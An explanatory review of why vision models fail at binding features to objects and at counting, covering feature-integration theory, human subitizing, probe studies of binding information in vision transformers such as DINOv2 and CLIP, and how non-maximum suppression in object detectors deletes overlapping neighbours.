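# Object binding and counting failures in vision models, and what they reveal

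## What binding and counting require of a vision system

Binding means representing which features belong to the same object, for example that the circle in a picture is blue and the square is red. Counting means finding out how many objects of some kind there are. People do both with little effort in ordinary scenes, but artificial vision systems often fail. Programs that mark out the objects in a photograph merge neighbouring objects into one. Models that answer questions about pictures attach a colour to the wrong shape or give the wrong number, and models that produce pictures draw five cups when the user asked for four, or a hand with six fingers. In each case, the system fails to keep objects separate at some point between the input and the output.

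### Why a list of features is not enough

A simple vision system might have four units, for red, blue, square and circle, each of which outputs 1 if its feature appears anywhere in the picture and 0 if it does not. A picture of a red square beside a blue circle gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and so does a picture of a blue square beside a red circle. Both outputs are correct, but nothing computed from them can recover which picture the system was given. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) uses this pair of scenes to explain what binding is for.

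Describing each object separately and then adding the descriptions does not preserve which color belongs to which shape. If the features are red, blue, square and circle, in that order, a red square (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle (0, 1, 0, 1) sum to 1, 1, 1, 1. A blue square (0, 1, 1, 0) and a red circle (1, 0, 0, 1) have the same sum. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces this problem to Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 work on early neural networks and uses the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg's name for it, the "superposition catastrophe". Treating location as another feature leads to the same problem. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) gives the classic example, a system with units for square, triangle, top and bottom. When a square and a triangle appear one above the other, all four units become active,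 whichever shape is on top. The paper also notes that most recognition benchmarks of the time avoided the problem because they let a system assume a single prominent object.

One way out is to give every combination of colour and shape its own entry.

| Scene | Red, blue, square, circle | Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
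| Blue square and red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The second code distinguishes the scenes, and with two colours and two shapes it needs no more entries than the first. But it grows much faster as features are added, because it needs an entry for every combination. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 entries in the first code and 100 in the second. Adding ten sizes and ten textures raises these totals to 40 and 10,000. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, call the first code compositional and the second conjunctive, and note that in a compositional code whatever a system learns about red triangles carries over easily to other red things. In a conjunctive code, the system has to learn about red squares separately.

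Campbell and colleagues conclude from this that a model that swaps colours between objects must be using a compositional code, since a purely conjunctive code doesn't represent colour separately from the object. On this view, binding errors are a side effect of a useful way of representing the world. The argument is sound for the two pure codes, but real networks may well use something in between. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) lists several such schemes, including codes in which units respond only coarsely to combinations of features.

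The conjunctive code also can't represent how many identical objects a scene contains, because two red squares switch on the same entry as one. A third code fixes this by keeping a separate list of features for each object. The original scene becomes two rows, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1. The swapped scene becomes 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 1. Two red squares become two identical rows. The code's size is the number of features times the number of objects, so five objects with 40 possible features take 200 entries, far fewer than 10,000. Networks with object slots, parts of memory reserved for one object at a time, work this way.

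Separate rows are useful only if the right features go into them, though. Greff and colleagues therefore distinguish segregation, which divides raw input into objects, from representation, which keeps the information about those objects apart afterwards. A system can fail at either. It may never have separated two overlapping cups, or it may have separated them and then pooled their colours at a later stage. Both failures can produce the same wrong answer, so finding the fault usually takes an experiment on the model's internals.

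### Feature integration and illusory conjunctions

*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) gives the best-known account of how people avoid such mix-ups. In this theory, the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation early, automatically and across the whole field of view at once. Identifying an object comes later and needs focused attention, which moves from one location to the next and acts as the "glue" that joins the features at each.

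Their first experiment tested this with a search task. Six people looked for a green T on cards holding 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The other letters were brown Ts and green Xs, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target. Each additional letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the search when the target was present and 67.1 when it was absent. This ratio of about one to two is expected if people check letters one by one and stop when they find the target, which on average happens halfway through. When people instead looked for any blue letter or an S, each additional letter added only 3.1 milliseconds on cards that held the target. On cards with one letter, the green T took no longer to find than the other targets, so the difficulty came from having several objects in view.

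If attention joins features into objects, then preventing it from settling on each object should produce wrong combinations. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this in 1982. As Treisman describes in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, viewers saw coloured letters and two digits for about 200 milliseconds, then had to report the digits first, followed by any letters they had seen and their colours. On about a third of trials they paired a colour with the wrong letter, nearly as often as they reported a correct pairing. Psychologists call these errors illusory conjunctions. Because some of them could be guesses, the usual control, as Henderson and McClelland (2020) explain in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, is to compare how often viewers report a feature that belonged to another item in the display with how often they report one that appeared nowhere in it. Only the excess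 of the first over the second counts as evidence of miscombination.

The errors are real, but researchers dispute their cause. Henderson and McClelland attribute most published cases to crowding, in which closely spaced items interfere with each other's perception. One experiment they review found swaps between neighbouring letters even when the display stayed up for 15 seconds, so a lack of time to attend is an unlikely cause. Swaps between widely separated items also occur, but under narrower conditions. In Henderson and McClelland's own experiments, it hardly mattered whether the second letter lay inside the attended region, although the theory implies that it should. *Demystifying visual awareness* suggests instead that the combined task of naming digits and letters is too complex to carry out at once. Treisman also reports that people find some conjunctions, such as colour with size,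 very quickly.

So the strict version of the theory, in which only attention binds features, is probably too strong. Two weaker claims still hold, and they are enough for comparing people with machines. Human vision sometimes pairs correct features wrongly, especially when several objects compete for processing in a short time, and people can correct for this by looking at objects one at a time. Campbell and colleagues propose that the failures of artificial models resemble those of human vision when it has to work too fast to look at each object in turn.

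### Subitizing, estimating and counting

People arrive at a number in three ways, which differ in speed and accuracy. *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation* recounts how William Stanley Jevons found in the nineteenth century that he could judge the number of beans in a box without error up to four, and became less and less accurate beyond that. The immediate, exact recognition of up to about four items is called subitizing, a term that dates from 1949. According to *Task-irrelevant spatial dividers facilitate counting and numerosity estimation* (Li, Nakashima and Yokosawa, 2018), each extra item within this range adds around 50 to 80 milliseconds to the time taken, and each extra item beyond it adds 200 to 300, which is roughly how long an adult takes to recite each number.

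Subitizing is not quite immediate. *Enumerating the forest before the trees* reports that, to name the number of items correctly three times out of four, people needed the display to remain effectively visible for 32 milliseconds for one item, 73 for two, 110 for three and 209 for four. Extra viewing time did not change the accuracy of estimation, which stayed at about 80 percent. Subitizing therefore seems to involve picking out individual items, while estimation seems to draw on the display as a whole.

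Estimation is fast and approximate. Psychologists attribute it to an approximate number sense, whose typical error grows in proportion to the number itself. Someone who is usually off by one for 10 dots will be off by about four for 40, and will find 40 and 44 about as hard to tell apart as 10 and 11. Researchers have long disagreed about whether subitizing is a separate mechanism or the same sense working on numbers so small that the error disappears. Li and colleagues cite experiments that matched the difficulty of small and large sets and still found much higher precision for one to four items, which favours a separate mechanism. But in *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges*, Cai, Hofstetter and colleagues (2021) found a continuum of brain responses to small and large numbers within the same maps. Either way, a vision model's high accuracy on three or four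 objects is no evidence that it can count, because neither subitizing nor estimating involves going through the items in turn.

Li and colleagues divide the attentional part of counting one by one into two steps, selecting an item not yet counted and marking those already counted. They had 20 students count between 12 and 47 white circles on a screen, sometimes with lines dividing the display into four or sixteen cells. The lines gave no information about the number of circles, but they made counting faster, and also more accurate for the larger sets. This is plausibly because a grid makes it easier to remember which areas one has already counted.

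Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, take their account of counting from Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel, who studied how children learn to count. Each item must receive exactly one tag, the tags must come in a fixed order, and the last tag gives the size of the set. The kind of item and the starting point should not matter. A vision system must therefore separate the instances (individual objects of a category), visit each one once, and report the total. Jia and colleagues classify errors accordingly. An omission is an object without a tag, a duplicate is a second tag on the same object, and a phantom is a tag on nothing. A count can also go wrong at the end, when the reported total differs from the number of tags.

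Instance merging, in which a system treats two or more objects as one, causes omissions before counting begins, and later steps cannot recover the missing objects. Errors can also cancel out. A system that skips one of ten cups and counts another twice will answer "ten". That answer is scored as fully correct under exact-match accuracy, the share of images for which the count is exactly right.

Counting and binding are partly separable. A system can count a row of identical black dots without pairing colours with shapes, as long as it keeps the dots distinct. Answering "How many red squares are there?" requires both. In a picture with two red circles, one red square and three blue squares, a system can correctly count three red things and four squares, but it can't work out from those totals alone that there is one red square.

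### Four kinds of model

Object detectors and segmenters locate objects in an existing image. A detector returns rectangles, each with a category and a confidence score. Detectors commonly propose several rectangles for the same object and then delete the surplus, which can also remove the rectangle around a real neighbouring object. A segmenter that only assigns a category to each pixel turns two touching sheep into a single patch of "sheep", while an instance segmenter has to produce a separate outline for each animal. The count from a detector or instance segmenter is the length of its output list, so merging objects directly lowers the count.

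A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and answers in text. An image generator produces an image from text. Most current generators are diffusion models, which begin with a random array, called the starting noise, and turn it into an image through many small denoising steps guided by the text. Neither a VLM nor a generator has to make a list of objects. A VLM can output the word "seven" without having gone through seven objects one by one. A generator asked for seven apples has to turn the number word into seven separate regions, usually with no step that checks the total.

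Many of these systems use a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into small squares called patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 196 of them. The network turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The embedding of a single patch is a patch token. The layers that follow use an operation called attention, which computes a score for every pair of tokens, converts the scores into weights, and updates each token with a weighted mixture of what the others contain. This operation runs for all patches at once, unlike attention in Treisman's sense, which deals with one place at a time.

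Patch boundaries also don't follow object boundaries. A large dog covers dozens of patches, and one patch at the edge of a crowd may contain parts of three people. The colour and shape within a patch start out tied to the same position, which gives the network a natural way to bind them. But when an object spans many patches, the network still needs a way to mark them as parts of one thing. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) sets out a method for measuring how much of this binding information survives inside the network.

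## How much binding information vision transformers hold

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Lianghuan Huang, Yihao Li and colleagues define binding as the number of bits of information that a network's internal activations contain about which objects are in a scene. This measure allows comparisons across layers, models and kinds of picture. It also distinguishes a network that has lost information about the features themselves from one that has lost only the information about how they are combined.

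### Binding as a quantity of information

The definition uses two lists, a feature code F and an object code O. Like the compositional code described earlier, F lists the features that appear anywhere in the scene. Like the conjunctive code, O lists the combinations of features that appear, such as a red square. Knowing which objects are present is enough to know which features are present, so O determines F, but F does not determine O.

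Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2. H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone looks at the network. H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the representation Z, for example all the embeddings in one layer. Binding information is the difference:

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

Suppose the two scenes with swapped colours, a red square with a blue circle and a blue square with a red circle, are equally likely. Both contain the same four features, so F never varies and H(F) = 0. There are two possible sets of objects, so H(O) = 1 bit. If Z is a pure feature list, it is the same for both scenes and leaves the whole bit uncertain, so I(O;Z) = 1 − 1 = 0. If Z keeps a separate row for each object, it leaves no uncertainty, so I(O;Z) = 1 bit. If Z always allows a guess with a 90 percent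 chance of being right, it leaves about 0.47 bits uncertain, so I(O;Z) is about 0.53 bits.

This measure also gives credit where no binding is needed. If every scene contains a single object, which is equally likely to be a red square, a red circle, a blue square or a blue circle, then H(O) = 2 bits and a feature list supplies both of them. A second version, conditioned on the features, removes this credit:

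I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

The subtraction works because O determines F, so the representation's information about objects is the sum of its information about features and what it adds about objects once the features are known. The difference is 2 − 2 = 0 for the single-object scenes. For the swapped colours, I(F;Z) = 0, so the two versions agree. Dividing either version by its largest possible value, H(O) or H(O|F) respectively, gives a share between 0 and 1.

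Like the conjunctive code, O cannot register a second red square unless position is treated as a feature, so it measures binding but only part of what counting requires.

### Estimating it with probes

Nobody can compute H(O|Z) directly for a real network, because Z consists of thousands of numbers. Researchers instead train a probe, a small model that predicts a given fact from the activations of another network, which stays fixed. The probe assigns probabilities to the possible answers. Its loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer, equals H(O|Z) + D, where D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones.

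D is never negative, so the loss is always at least the true uncertainty, and a weak probe understates the binding information. In the two-scene example, a probe that can't use the relevant activations gives each scene a probability of one half. Its loss is 1 bit and the estimate is zero, even if Z separates the scenes perfectly.

The conditioned version does not have the same guarantee because it needs a second probe for the features. If that probe is weak, it underestimates I(F;Z), and subtracting that estimate leaves too large a remainder.

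Huang, Li and colleagues prove that a network can't add binding information as it processes an image, because everything it computes comes from the pixels. The pixels therefore hold all of it, and a powerful enough probe could find it there. A high score is informative when the probe is simple, because it then means the network has put the information in a form that is easy to read.

### The summary token and the patch tokens

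Most vision transformers add a summary token, an extra embedding that gathers information from the whole image. Many systems use this token to represent the image. Huang, Li and colleagues compared the summary token with the full set of patch tokens in DINOv2-Large, a 2023 model trained on unlabeled images.

The test pictures used eight colours and eight shapes. Each showed 18 non-overlapping objects, chosen from the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes, so an average of three objects shared each colour. Across the test set, H(O) was 39.9 bits and H(F) was 7.0 bits.

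| Input | Probe | Binding information | Share of total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Four-layer network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The linear probe computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, and almost everything it finds can be explained by the features alone. A quadratic probe also weights products of pairs of entries, so it can respond to red and square in combination. The four-layer network is about 46 times as large as the quadratic probe but does only slightly better. This suggests that the summary token holds less than half of the binding information, though the probe results are only lower bounds on how much it holds.

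The attention probe takes a weighted average of the patch tokens and learns separate weights for each kind of object. When the object is present, the highest weight almost always falls on its patch. An object's colour and shape also start out in the same place in these pictures, so the 92.2 percent result does not show that the network can assemble an object that spans many patches.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) found the same contrast in SigLIP, a 2023 model trained to match images with text. A probe had to name the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. It scored only if it was right on both the original picture and an edited one in which the target had swapped its colour or shape with another object. Guessing gives 2.8 percent. Probes on the summary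 embedding reached 3.2 percent, and probes on the plain average of all patch tokens reached 3.5 percent. A probe that learned where to look reached 93.5 percent, close to the 99.3 percent reached by a probe given the target's location. With the target alone in the picture, every probe scored at least 99.6 percent.

Averaging explains much of the loss. SigLIP divides the image into 729 patches, so if a target covers four of them, a change in its colour shrinks to about half a percent of its original size in the average, while every other object adds its own variation. The gap was smaller on photographs. One test there required the colours of two objects of the same category, such as the upper and the lower animal. The global probes identified both colours correctly about 4 percent of the time, the selective probe 17 percent, and the probe with the correct location 33 percent. The last figure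 is low partly because the photographs' colour labels are noisy.

### Differences between models and scenes

Huang, Li and colleagues also compared DINOv2 with CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for matching images with captions. They tested both models at two image resolutions on coloured shapes, computer-rendered solids (CLEVR), and photographs from Visual Genome labelled with either colours or the most common attributes. The table gives the share of binding information beyond features.

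| Model | Coloured shapes | CLEVR | Photographs, colours | Photographs, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

These probes read the summary token together with the average of the patch tokens, so their figures are comparable with the summary-token figures above but not with the 92.2 percent. Higher resolution helped on every dataset, though very little on two. Neither model did better on every dataset. The figures for photographs are less certain because estimating H(O|F) there required assuming that objects occur independently, which is false of real scenes.

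When the team varied the number of colours and shapes from one to seven each, CLIP's share fell as the scenes became more complex and more objects had features in common. The number of possible arrangements rose from one to almost nine trillion, and CLIP's share fell much more slowly than that.

Occlusion, in which one object hides part of another, also reduced the share. Lowering the camera in CLEVR scenes, so that front objects covered more of those behind, cut DINOv2's share from 58.7 percent to 45.0 percent. Some of this drop may come from the change in viewing angle itself.

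### Whether two patches belong to the same object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested directly whether networks encode which patches belong to the same object. They trained a probe to predict, from the embeddings of two patches in a photograph, whether both came from the same object. Most pairs do not, so always answering "different" is right 72.6 percent of the time. A threshold on the distance between the two embeddings is right 77.2 percent of the time.

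The best probe was quadratic. For patch embeddings x and y, it computes xᵀWy + b, where W is a learned matrix of weights and b is a constant, and converts the result into a probability that the patches belong to the same object. A linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the two scores. If patches of object A score 1 and patches of object B score 3, same-object pairs total 2 or 6 and mixed pairs total 4, so no single threshold separates same-object pairs from mixed ones.

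Probes that assigned each patch to a category or a numbered object and then compared the assignments also did worse than the full quadratic probe. A quadratic probe that could only multiply matching entries of the two embeddings did worse too, which suggests that the signal is spread across many dimensions.

| Model | Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Consistency across views | 86.7% |
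| DINOv2-Base | Consistency across views | 87.5% |
| DINOv2-Large | Consistency across views | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | Consistency across views | 88.8% |
| ViT-Large | Category labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-Large | Captions | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-Large | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |

The largest DINOv2 model was not the best, and the training objective mattered more than size. DINOv2 learns to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image, which rewards features that stay consistent for an object across crops. The masked autoencoder (MAE), from 2022, learns to reconstruct missing patches and scored only 3.7 points above the trivial baseline. Because the four Large models share the same basic architecture, Li and colleagues conclude that binding is acquired in training. But the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

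One cue is the continuity of an object's outline. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained same-object probes on pictures of two identical blobs, then rotated or rearranged the patches to break the outlines. Accuracy generally fell but stayed far above chance, so closeness and similar surfaces also matter. They traced the cue to particular attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights. These heads, mostly in the first four layers, attend more strongly between neighbouring patches when a curve continues from one to the next. Disabling the five most sensitive heads often reduced the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones.

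Identical objects are harder to distinguish because two patches with the same content can differ only through their position. Li and colleagues gave DINOv2-Large a picture of two identical red cars and found that the middle layers represented them separately, while the last layers increasingly represented them as one object. Each patch's position also became harder to decode near the top of the network. The model seems to merge the two instances in its representation, although the evidence comes from a few constructed pictures.

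To test whether the signal matters, the team then took the part of each embedding that the probe uses, at layer 18 of 24, and shuffled it among the image's patches. Average intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between a predicted and a true region divided by the total area they cover, fell from 35.1 to 28.2 percent for outlining individual objects and from 44.1 to 39.2 percent for labelling regions by category. DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When the team instead replaced each patch's part with the average for its true object, IoU for individual objects rose to 37.0 percent.

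The improvement is more informative than the damage, because shuffling any large part of an embedding would probably cause damage. Neither result proves that the network normally uses the signal in this way, and Li and colleagues do not claim a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

### Distance, category and occlusion

A single accuracy figure hides where the signal fails. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's estimate that two patches belong together changes with the distance between them, using only pairs that really do come from the same object. In DINOv3, the 2025 successor to DINOv2, the estimate on the COCO photographs fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The decline fits

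P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how fast the signal fades, and c is the floor at which it levels off. Here λ was about 5.5, so the part above the floor shrinks to 37 percent of its value with every 5.5 patches, and c was about 0.43. CLIP showed a similar curve. In MAE the signal was too close to chance to measure a decline.

The probe correctly joined 97.5 percent of patch pairs within objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6 percent within objects of 64 or more. Distance seems to explain the gap. Large objects have more patches that are far apart, and at a given distance the probe was almost equally accurate for objects of different sizes.

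The decline appeared with three types of probe, which Singal takes as evidence that it comes from the representation rather than the probe. But the training pairs were balanced only between "same" and "different", not by distance, and nearby patches in photographs are more likely to share an object. Any good probe could therefore learn to judge distant pairs less likely to match, so some of the decline may come from the statistics of photographs. Singal considers the decline largely expected and puts more weight on the floor, which appears to depend on the object's category.

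The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at telling two objects apart when they belonged to the same class. The gap remained after Singal matched the pairs for distance and object size, and it was about twice the gap for a simple comparison of embeddings. This matters for counting because two neighbouring sheep are more at risk of being merged than a sheep and a dog.

Occlusion, by contrast, had no clear effect. Partly hidden objects at first seemed to be bound 8 to 10 points better, but they also tended to be larger, and matching for size reduced the difference to about one point or less. This doesn't contradict the CLEVR result, because Huang, Li and colleagues measured whether a pooled description of the scene still held the right combinations of features, whereas Singal compared pairs of patches. Two visible patches of a half-hidden car can still match each other when the pooled description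 has lost the car's colour.

*Objects as Addresses* (Sabri et al., 2026) controlled for both distance and category. It compared pairs of patches within one object with pairs spanning two objects of the same category, separated by the same distance and direction. The score is the chance that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair, so guessing scores 0.5. When pairs were not matched for position, closeness alone scored 0.79. Some of the 90.2 percent accuracy in the earlier test therefore probably reflects closeness and category.

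With the matching in place, plain similarity between patch embeddings scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models. In each attention head, every patch has a query and a key, and it draws the most information from patches whose keys match its query. The best comparison based on queries, keys or attention weights did better than plain similarity, scoring between 0.62 and 0.81 depending on the model and the set of photographs. Since the network computes queries and keys from the embeddings, the embeddings must already contain the binding information, in a form that plain similarity does not reveal.

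MAE, which did poorly in the earlier tests, reached 0.81, level with DINOv3. The model therefore has the signal, but it is hard to read from the patch embeddings. Some late attention heads also kept identical copies of a zebra apart. Patches of each copy drew information from a different region of the image, and that region moved when the copy did. Individual objects may thus remain separate in the attention pattern after the embeddings have begun to merge them.

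### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can read, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step reads. One way to check is to remove the information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reviews 2021 work that did this with language models and found that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the property matters to the task.

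A probe can miss activations that drive a model's answer and find information that has no effect on it. Huang and Chang (2025) showed both in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a small vision transformer that they had trained to count up to ten black shapes, which it did without error. They ran it on a picture of two objects, deleted one object and ran it again, then copied the remaining object's activation from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although that object was in both pictures and probes could read the count from object tokens there only poorly. In the last layers, probes read the count from the object tokens with more than 90 percent accuracy, but copying those tokens' activations did not change the answer. The experiment covers only this network and 20 pairs of pictures.

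Sabri and colleagues edited one attention head's query for a single patch on one person so that it targeted the region of another person in the same photograph. That head's attention switched to the second person. Other heads in later layers shifted slightly but still attended more to the first. The query component therefore controls where that head attends, but changing it does not reassign the patch to another object throughout the network.

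In vision-language models, a probe applied only to the objects' embeddings may miss some of the relevant information. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swapped the embeddings of the left and right strips of an image to test whether the model relied on them for the order of two objects. It concluded that information about the order is spread over the background as well as the objects.

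CLIP is the clearest example of a model that holds binding information but doesn't use it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear probes to name the colour of a given object in CLEVR scenes with two objects. Using CLIP's embedding of the whole image, the probes were right 96 percent of the time. With an encoder trained only to register which attributes were present, without linking them to objects, they were right 66 percent of the time, so much of CLIP's score, but not all of it, can be reached without binding. Yet when CLIP itself had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 56 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. A linear adjustment to the text embeddings improved its choices without any change to the image encoder.

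## How object detectors lose overlapping neighbours

The networks in the last section can encode which patches belong to the same object, but they don't have to list the objects. An object detector must list them, and it can still lose one at the last step, when it deletes surplus boxes.

### From candidate boxes to a list

*Learning non-maximum suppression* (Hosang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) describes three steps that detectors of the time shared. The detector proposes many candidate boxes, scores each for how likely it is to contain an object, and merges boxes that seem to cover the same one. Faster R-CNN, a 2015 detector that still serves as a baseline, starts with boxes of several sizes and shapes at every position of a grid over the image. It keeps roughly the 6,000 best (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, *Soft-NMS*, 2017) and removes near-copies. A second network then gives each remaining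 box a category, a score and a more exact position. This adjustment often moves several boxes onto the same object, so the detector has to remove duplicates again.

To find duplicates, it compares boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes of the same size have width w and one is shifted sideways by s, their IoU is (w − s)/(w + s), whatever their height.

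Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then thins out the list. The usual version, greedy NMS, works as follows:

1. Move the box with the highest score to the output list.
2. Delete every remaining box whose IoU with that box exceeds a fixed threshold, often 0.5.
3. Repeat both steps until no candidates remain.

Non-maximum suppression usually runs separately for each category, so it can delete a sheep's box for overlapping another sheep's, but not for overlapping a dog's. It uses only the positions and scores of the boxes, not the image itself.

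### Duplicates against neighbours

Suppose two people each fill a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the second stands 30 pixels to the right of the first. Their boxes share 70 × 200 = 14,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 14,000 = 26,000, so their IoU is 0.54. The detector gives the first person a score of 0.95 and the second 0.80. It also produces a duplicate box for the first person, 28 pixels to the left of the original, with a score of 0.70. The duplicate's IoU is 0.56 with the first person's box and 0.27 with the second's.

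| NMS threshold | Second person | Duplicate | Resulting count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Deleted | Deleted | 1 |
| 0.6 | Kept | Kept | 3 |

A threshold of 0.55 would give the right answer here, but only because the duplicate overlaps the first box slightly more than the neighbour does. If the duplicate lay 32 pixels away, its IoU would be 0.52, and any threshold low enough to delete it would also delete the second person's box.

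Hosang and colleagues argue that suppression has to be wide enough to remove every duplicate box around an object but narrow enough to keep the boxes around its neighbours. A wide setting does both when objects are far apart. In a crowd, greedy NMS has to give up either precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, or recall, the share of objects it finds.

Detectors produce duplicate detections because two windows that differ by a few pixels show almost the same content, and a robust classifier gives similar scores to similar inputs. Training strengthens this tendency because it usually treats every box that overlaps an object enough as a correct example. A detector that scores each window independently will therefore give several high scores to one object. To give exactly one, it needs a training loss that penalises second detections, and it needs to process neighbouring boxes jointly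 so that the score of one can depend on the others.

An independent classifier could learn to respond only to a perfectly placed box, so the argument shows only that the task is very unnatural for such a detector. Still, experience supports the argument. Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Detection in Crowded Scenes* that early versions of the YOLO detector tied each object to a single box during training and still needed NMS, because one box carried no information about whether another already covered the object.

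### Repairs that keep the deletion step

Many tests of possible fixes use CrowdHuman, a 2018 collection of photographs with about 23 people per image. Chu and colleagues counted an average of 2.4 overlaps with an IoU above 0.5 per CrowdHuman image, compared with 0.32 in CityPersons, a collection of street scenes. The main CrowdHuman test uses boxes around the whole body, including parts that other people hide.

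A detection usually counts as correct if its IoU with a true box is at least 0.5. Average precision (AP) is the share of detected boxes that are correct, averaged as the score cut-off falls and the detector finds more of the people. The miss rate is the share of people the detector fails to find, averaged over strict cut-offs that allow between one false box per hundred images and one per image. The Jaccard index is the number of correct matches divided by the total number of people and detected boxes, counting each matched pair once, at the best single cut-off. Higher AP and Jaccard scores are better, as is a lower miss rate.

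Chu and colleagues ran a version of Faster R-CNN with several removal rules on CrowdHuman, then added their own method. All figures are percentages.

| Method | AP | Miss rate | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMS, threshold 0.4 | 80.7 | 44.6 | 76.3 |
| NMS, threshold 0.5 | 85.8 | 42.9 | 79.8 |
| NMS, threshold 0.6 | 88.1 | 45.4 | 79.4 |
| NMS, threshold 0.7 | 87.1 | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| Soft-NMS | 88.2 | 42.9 | 79.8 |
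| Two predictions per candidate | 90.7 | 41.4 | 82.3 |

No threshold is best on every measure. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increases AP because the detector keeps more real neighbours, but it also keeps more false boxes, which raises the miss rate. At 0.5, the detector found 85.0 percent of the people whose boxes did not overlap anyone else's by more than half, but only 64.9 percent of the others.

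Soft-NMS, the method of Bodla and colleagues, lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. In the linear version, a box with score s whose overlap (IoU) with the current best box exceeds the threshold gets the score s(1 − IoU). In the Gaussian version, every remaining box gets s·e^(−IoU²/σ), so the score changes smoothly with the overlap. A larger σ makes the penalty milder.

In the example above, the linear version lowers the second person's score from 0.80 to 0.37 and the duplicate's from 0.70 to 0.31. A final cut-off of 0.35 would give the right count, but a cut-off of 0.5 would remove both boxes and one of 0.3 would keep both. If the duplicate had started at 0.90, it would still rank above the second person, and no cut-off could remove it while keeping the second person.

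Soft-NMS thus moves much of the difficulty from the overlap threshold to the score cut-off. This fits Chu and colleagues' results, in which AP, measured across all cut-offs, rose by 2.4 points while the other two measures did not change. At a cut-off of 0.7, Soft-NMS found the same number of overlapping people as ordinary NMS. In *FeatureNMS*, Salscheider (2020) used a different detector and boxes around only the visible part of each person. Soft-NMS reduced AP from 66.0 to 62.8 percent in that test.

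Salscheider's own method adds information about appearance. The detector learns embeddings that are close together for boxes on the same person and far apart for boxes on different people. Two boxes with an IoU of 0.1 or less count as different people, and two with an IoU above 0.9 count as the same person. Between these limits, the method decides by the distance between their embeddings. This raised AP to 68.7 percent, and using the embeddings alone for every pair gave 68.4 percent. The method uses the kind of same-object signal that probes find in vision transformers. It has a similar weakness, since it sometimes deletes a real person whose embedding is too close to a neighbour's.

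*NMS-Loss* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2021) kept greedy NMS but changed the detector's training. Its loss pulls a surviving duplicate towards the best box on the same person, so that NMS will delete it. It also pushes apart boxes on different people, but only when those boxes overlap more than the people's true boxes do. On CityPersons, each part alone reduced the miss rate from 11.2 to 10.6 percent, and both together reduced it to 10.1 percent. This suggests that surviving duplicates and deleted neighbours did about equal harm on that dataset.

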